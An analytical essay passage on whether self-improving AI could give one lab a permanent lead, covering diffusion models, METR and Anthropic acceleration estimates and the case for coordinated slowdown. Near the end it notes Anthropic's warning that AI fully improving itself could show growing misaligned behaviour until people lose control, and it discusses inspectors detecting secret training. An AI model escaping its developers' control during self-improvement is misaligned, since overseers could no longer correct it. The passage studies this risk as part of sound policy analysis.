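For a lead to grow by itself, the gains must also compound. A better programming tool gives research a one-time speedup, but compounding requires each improvement in a model to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

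Self-improving AI would make a lead permanent only if the leader kept its gains to itself. If rivals automate their own research a few months later, or copy what the leader's AI discovers, the extra speed gives the leader only a temporary advantage. The leader would also have to use that advantage to gain something rivals can't take back, such as control of the chip supply or military power. If AI research reached a natural limit before then, the leader would stop improving and rivals would catch up.

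### Feedback against diffusion

A deliberately simplified formula shows how the main forces combine:

growth rate of the lead = feedback − diffusion

Feedback is how fast the leader's advantage in capability would grow if rivals learned nothing from the leader. Diffusion is how fast the advantage would shrink if better AI did not help with research. With feedback of 0.3 a year and diffusion of 0.9, the lead shrinks at a rate of 0.6 a year and halves in about 14 months. If feedback rises to 1.2 while diffusion stays at 0.9, the lead grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in about 28 months. These numbers are illustrations, and real rates would change over time, but a decline of 0.6 a year is in the middle of the range that Zhang and colleagues estimated for labs that had pulled ahead.

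In this formula, a lead grows if feedback is stronger than diffusion, regardless of the lead's size. Even a lab that is a year ahead will lose its advantage if diffusion is stronger.

A lead can also grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, three months apart, and learn nothing from each other. However fast their research becomes, the follower reaches each point three months after the leader. But if progress becomes four times as fast, those three months contain what used to be a year of progress. If customers cared about capability as much as they do now, and both models had the same price, the follower's model would get about half as much use as the leader's at the old pace, about a quarter at twice that pace, and about 6% at four times that pace.

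Faster progress could therefore make a short delay much more damaging without making any lead permanent. Commercial pressure to hurry would rise either way, but a lab that fell behind would have another chance to catch up as soon as progress slowed.

### Decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) develops a fuller model of the same problem. A decisive economic advantage is an early lead in AI that reinforces itself through the economy. Gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter unless a large outside shock intervenes.

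The definition of a decisive economic advantage covers any leader able to dominate, whether or not it intends to. It requires less than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which would be enough for complete world domination. Sytsma adds that a decisive economic advantage need not last forever, because the conditions behind it can change, so even this is not quite the permanent lead promised in the argument for racing.

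The model's leader and follower are rival economic blocs, not companies. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment (how widely each uses AI) and hardware. A lead in each would normally fade at a yearly rate, written *d*₁ for technology, *d*₂ for deployment and *d*₃ for hardware. Leads fade because knowledge spreads, rivals imitate products that work, the leader's own market fills up, and other countries build chip factories and data centers. Three feedback loops can overcome these forces.

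| Loop | How it works | When the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | *d*₁ is negative, so the technology lead grows instead of fading |
| Learning from deployment | Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI gets wider use | *βρ* > *d*₁*d*₂ |
| Reinvested profit | Higher income buys more computers, which allow more use and more learning | *βμ* > *d*₁(*d*₃ − *μ*) |

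Here *β* measures how much a lead in deployment adds to the lead in technology, *ρ* measures how much having better technology adds to deployment, and *μ* measures how much extra income adds to hardware. The condition for learning from deployment applies when computers are plentiful, and the condition for reinvested profit applies when a shortage of computers limits deployment.

Suppose a lead in any of the three areas fades at 0.2 a year. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the gap widens even without self-improvement. Eventually the leader wants to use more AI than its computers can run. If *μ* is 0.05, *βμ* is then only 0.015, which is less than 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.05), or 0.03, and the gap begins to close. A shortage of chips can thus help the follower catch up. If *β* were 0.9, however, *βμ* would be 0.045, and the leader could spend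 enough to keep widening the gap despite the shortage.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage ranged from 3 to 24 months. The blocs moved back toward parity in about a fifth of the runs, and the gap kept widening in the rest. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those runs, 96% included self-improvement, and nearly all of the remaining 4% depended on reinvested profit.

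A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly affected which regime a run fell into. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that converged stayed at about a fifth.

These shares depend on the range chosen for the self-improvement term, so they are not odds. Sytsma drew the term evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so in five-eighths of the runs a technology lead reinforced itself before any other loop came into play. Someone who thought self-reinforcement unlikely could choose a different range and find that most leads fade. "Decisive" also covers some mild outcomes. In the runs where the gap widened but didn't reach a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

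To reach 0.50, the top of that range, Sytsma makes two assumptions that favor the leader: only the leader has automated its research, and a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have imitated what they can. If a twentieth remained instead, the same calculation would give about 0.1. In choosing that fraction, Sytsma comes close to assuming the answer that the model is supposed to provide.

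Labs probably also lose leads faster than blocs do. The fastest rate at which Sytsma lets a technology lead fade is 0.30 a year, about half the rate that Zhang and colleagues estimated for AI developers. The reinvestment loop should also be weaker between companies. A bloc that falls behind has to pay for new computers out of a smaller income, whereas Google can support a lagging AI lab with money from search advertising, and a start-up can ask investors for money.

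### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most evidence that self-improvement has begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The increase is remarkable, but it doesn't show Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, because one of them may have automated just as much without publishing a figure.

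Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at around twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

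On an index of benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, compared with 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. This difference may not mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals, because both of METR's explanations for it concern measurement. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

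Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than progress has. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and the quality of the methods. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so AI must multiply labor by four to nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

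Cotra assumes that labor and computing matter equally, so the pace of research rises only with the square root of labor, which helps followers. If one lab's AI made its researchers ten times as productive as a rival's, and both had the same computers, it would improve its methods only about three times as fast. A rival with ten times as many computers for experiments would keep up. Under this assumption, a lead in automated research helps much less without a lead in computing. However, the assumption is only a convenient starting point, and Cotra stresses that the estimate of ten is very uncertain.

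Whether self-improvement compounds is harder to settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one of METR's main conclusions was that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. If that remains true, feedback will strengthen, but a bottleneck might appear only once research is much faster than it is now.

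Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the lab's AI research and development as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Yet Google was catching up. Its new model, Argon, scored 53 on the quality index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and up from 30 for Google's previous model of that class. Google attributed the unusually high score to more computing and organizational investment, according to Decrypt. Only selected users could try Argon at first, and it cost more to run than one of OpenAI's cheaper models that scored almost as well. Still, Google had matched a leader's score while reporting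 no general speed-up from AI, which would be surprising if self-improvement had already made the lead impossible to close.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in late November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so he may have meant something well short of automated research. His remark is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant acceleration unless the situation had changed or he was using a looser standard. If he is right, AI is speeding up research at more than one lab, and Anthropic's rivals have at least part of the advantage that was supposed to leave them behind.

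In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put the world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

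Their forecast gives a date for the first company to get there. Whether that company would keep its lead depends on how soon the second company followed and what the first did in the meantime. METR's study of one lab provides little evidence about either.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. On that timetable, a lead held in 2026 would have to last through some 14 years of competition, and at a decline of 0.6 a year, almost nothing would be left of it. But a 20% chance is large enough that a lab leader who accepted Erdil's odds and believed that the first lab would win everything might still decide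 to race.

### How followers catch up

People carry knowledge between labs when they change jobs, but automation could make this less common. If AI makes the discoveries, fewer people will know about them, so competitors will learn less by hiring the leader's staff. Theft would become more valuable, however, because anyone who copied the parameters of the leader's best model would acquire all of the leader's automated researchers at once.

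Published results save rivals from repeating failed experiments. A product can also help them just by showing that something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, which reasoned at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

AI itself may speed up this kind of imitation. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper from its code is much easier than working out a secret method, but a follower whose AI systems are good at research should be able to test many guesses about what the leader did.

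Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they can use the better model. A lab could prevent rivals from distilling its strongest model by keeping it for its own research, and would have more reason to do so as the model became more useful for research.

Anthropic already seems to be limiting diffusion. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This suggests that Anthropic believes rivals could quickly use its methods if they learned them. A lead might therefore grow even if feedback stayed below 0.9. If secrecy cut diffusion to 0.4, feedback of 0.5 would be enough.

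A leader would find it harder to cut rivals off from shared suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading labs, and Anthropic rents computers from companies that build competing models. A very profitable leader could try to buy up the supply, but chipmakers have good reason not to depend on one customer, and governments would probably object. Governments also restrict supply themselves. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), also by Sytsma, finds that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

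Less knowledge could thus spread through staff and released products just as the feedback from self-improvement grows stronger. Computing and independent discovery should still help followers. A lasting lead is possible on these assumptions, but the evidence so far shows only faster research. Nobody has shown that the gaps between leading labs are widening with each generation of models.

### Why a permanent lead could be a reason to slow down

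If the first lab would win permanently, each lab has a stronger reason to hurry but also more to lose from racing. Suppose five equally good labs compete for one permanent prize. Each has a 20% chance of winning it and an 80% chance of being shut out forever. If they could agree to advance together and share the gains equally, each would get a fifth for certain. Before counting the danger of racing, the two options are worth the same on average, but most people would prefer the certain share. The argument for an agreement is even stronger for a country that fears permanent domination by another.

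The danger would also be greatest while AI was improving itself. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that if AI fully took over its own improvement, occasional misaligned behavior could become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control. Sytsma's model leaves out this risk by assuming that AI always does what its operators intend. Without that assumption, the lab that pulls ahead might not win, because it might not control what it has built.

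Belief in a permanent lead could also cause conflict before anyone has one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants planned an American response to artificial general intelligence. Those who thought the technology gave a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

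Sytsma's simulations suggest why a follower might act against the leader early. When AI could improve itself and a hundredfold gap was developing, strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented that gap only 12% of the time if they began once the leader was five times richer, and about 25% of the time if they began early. Without self-improvement, the late restrictions worked 93% of the time. A government that took these results seriously might try to cripple a rival's AI program while the lead was still small and nobody knew whether it would last.

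A lab with a lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a November report by Ars Technica that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and would delay any AI self-improvement by two weeks. For a lab three months ahead, two weeks is about a sixth of its lead. This is a modest sacrifice, but a lab convinced that every day counts would probably not make it.

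A common pace would also need an agreed way to tell when self-improvement had become dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a lab and an evaluator with access to its private data can disagree about this, rivals who see only public information will find it much harder to trust each other.

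Monitoring can be less strict if diffusion erodes leads quickly. If leads fade at a rate of 0.6 a year, a lab that secretly ran ahead for two months would lose half its advantage in a little over a year, and the other labs could respond after finding out. If leads grow, the same two months could be decisive, so inspectors would have to detect secret training within weeks.
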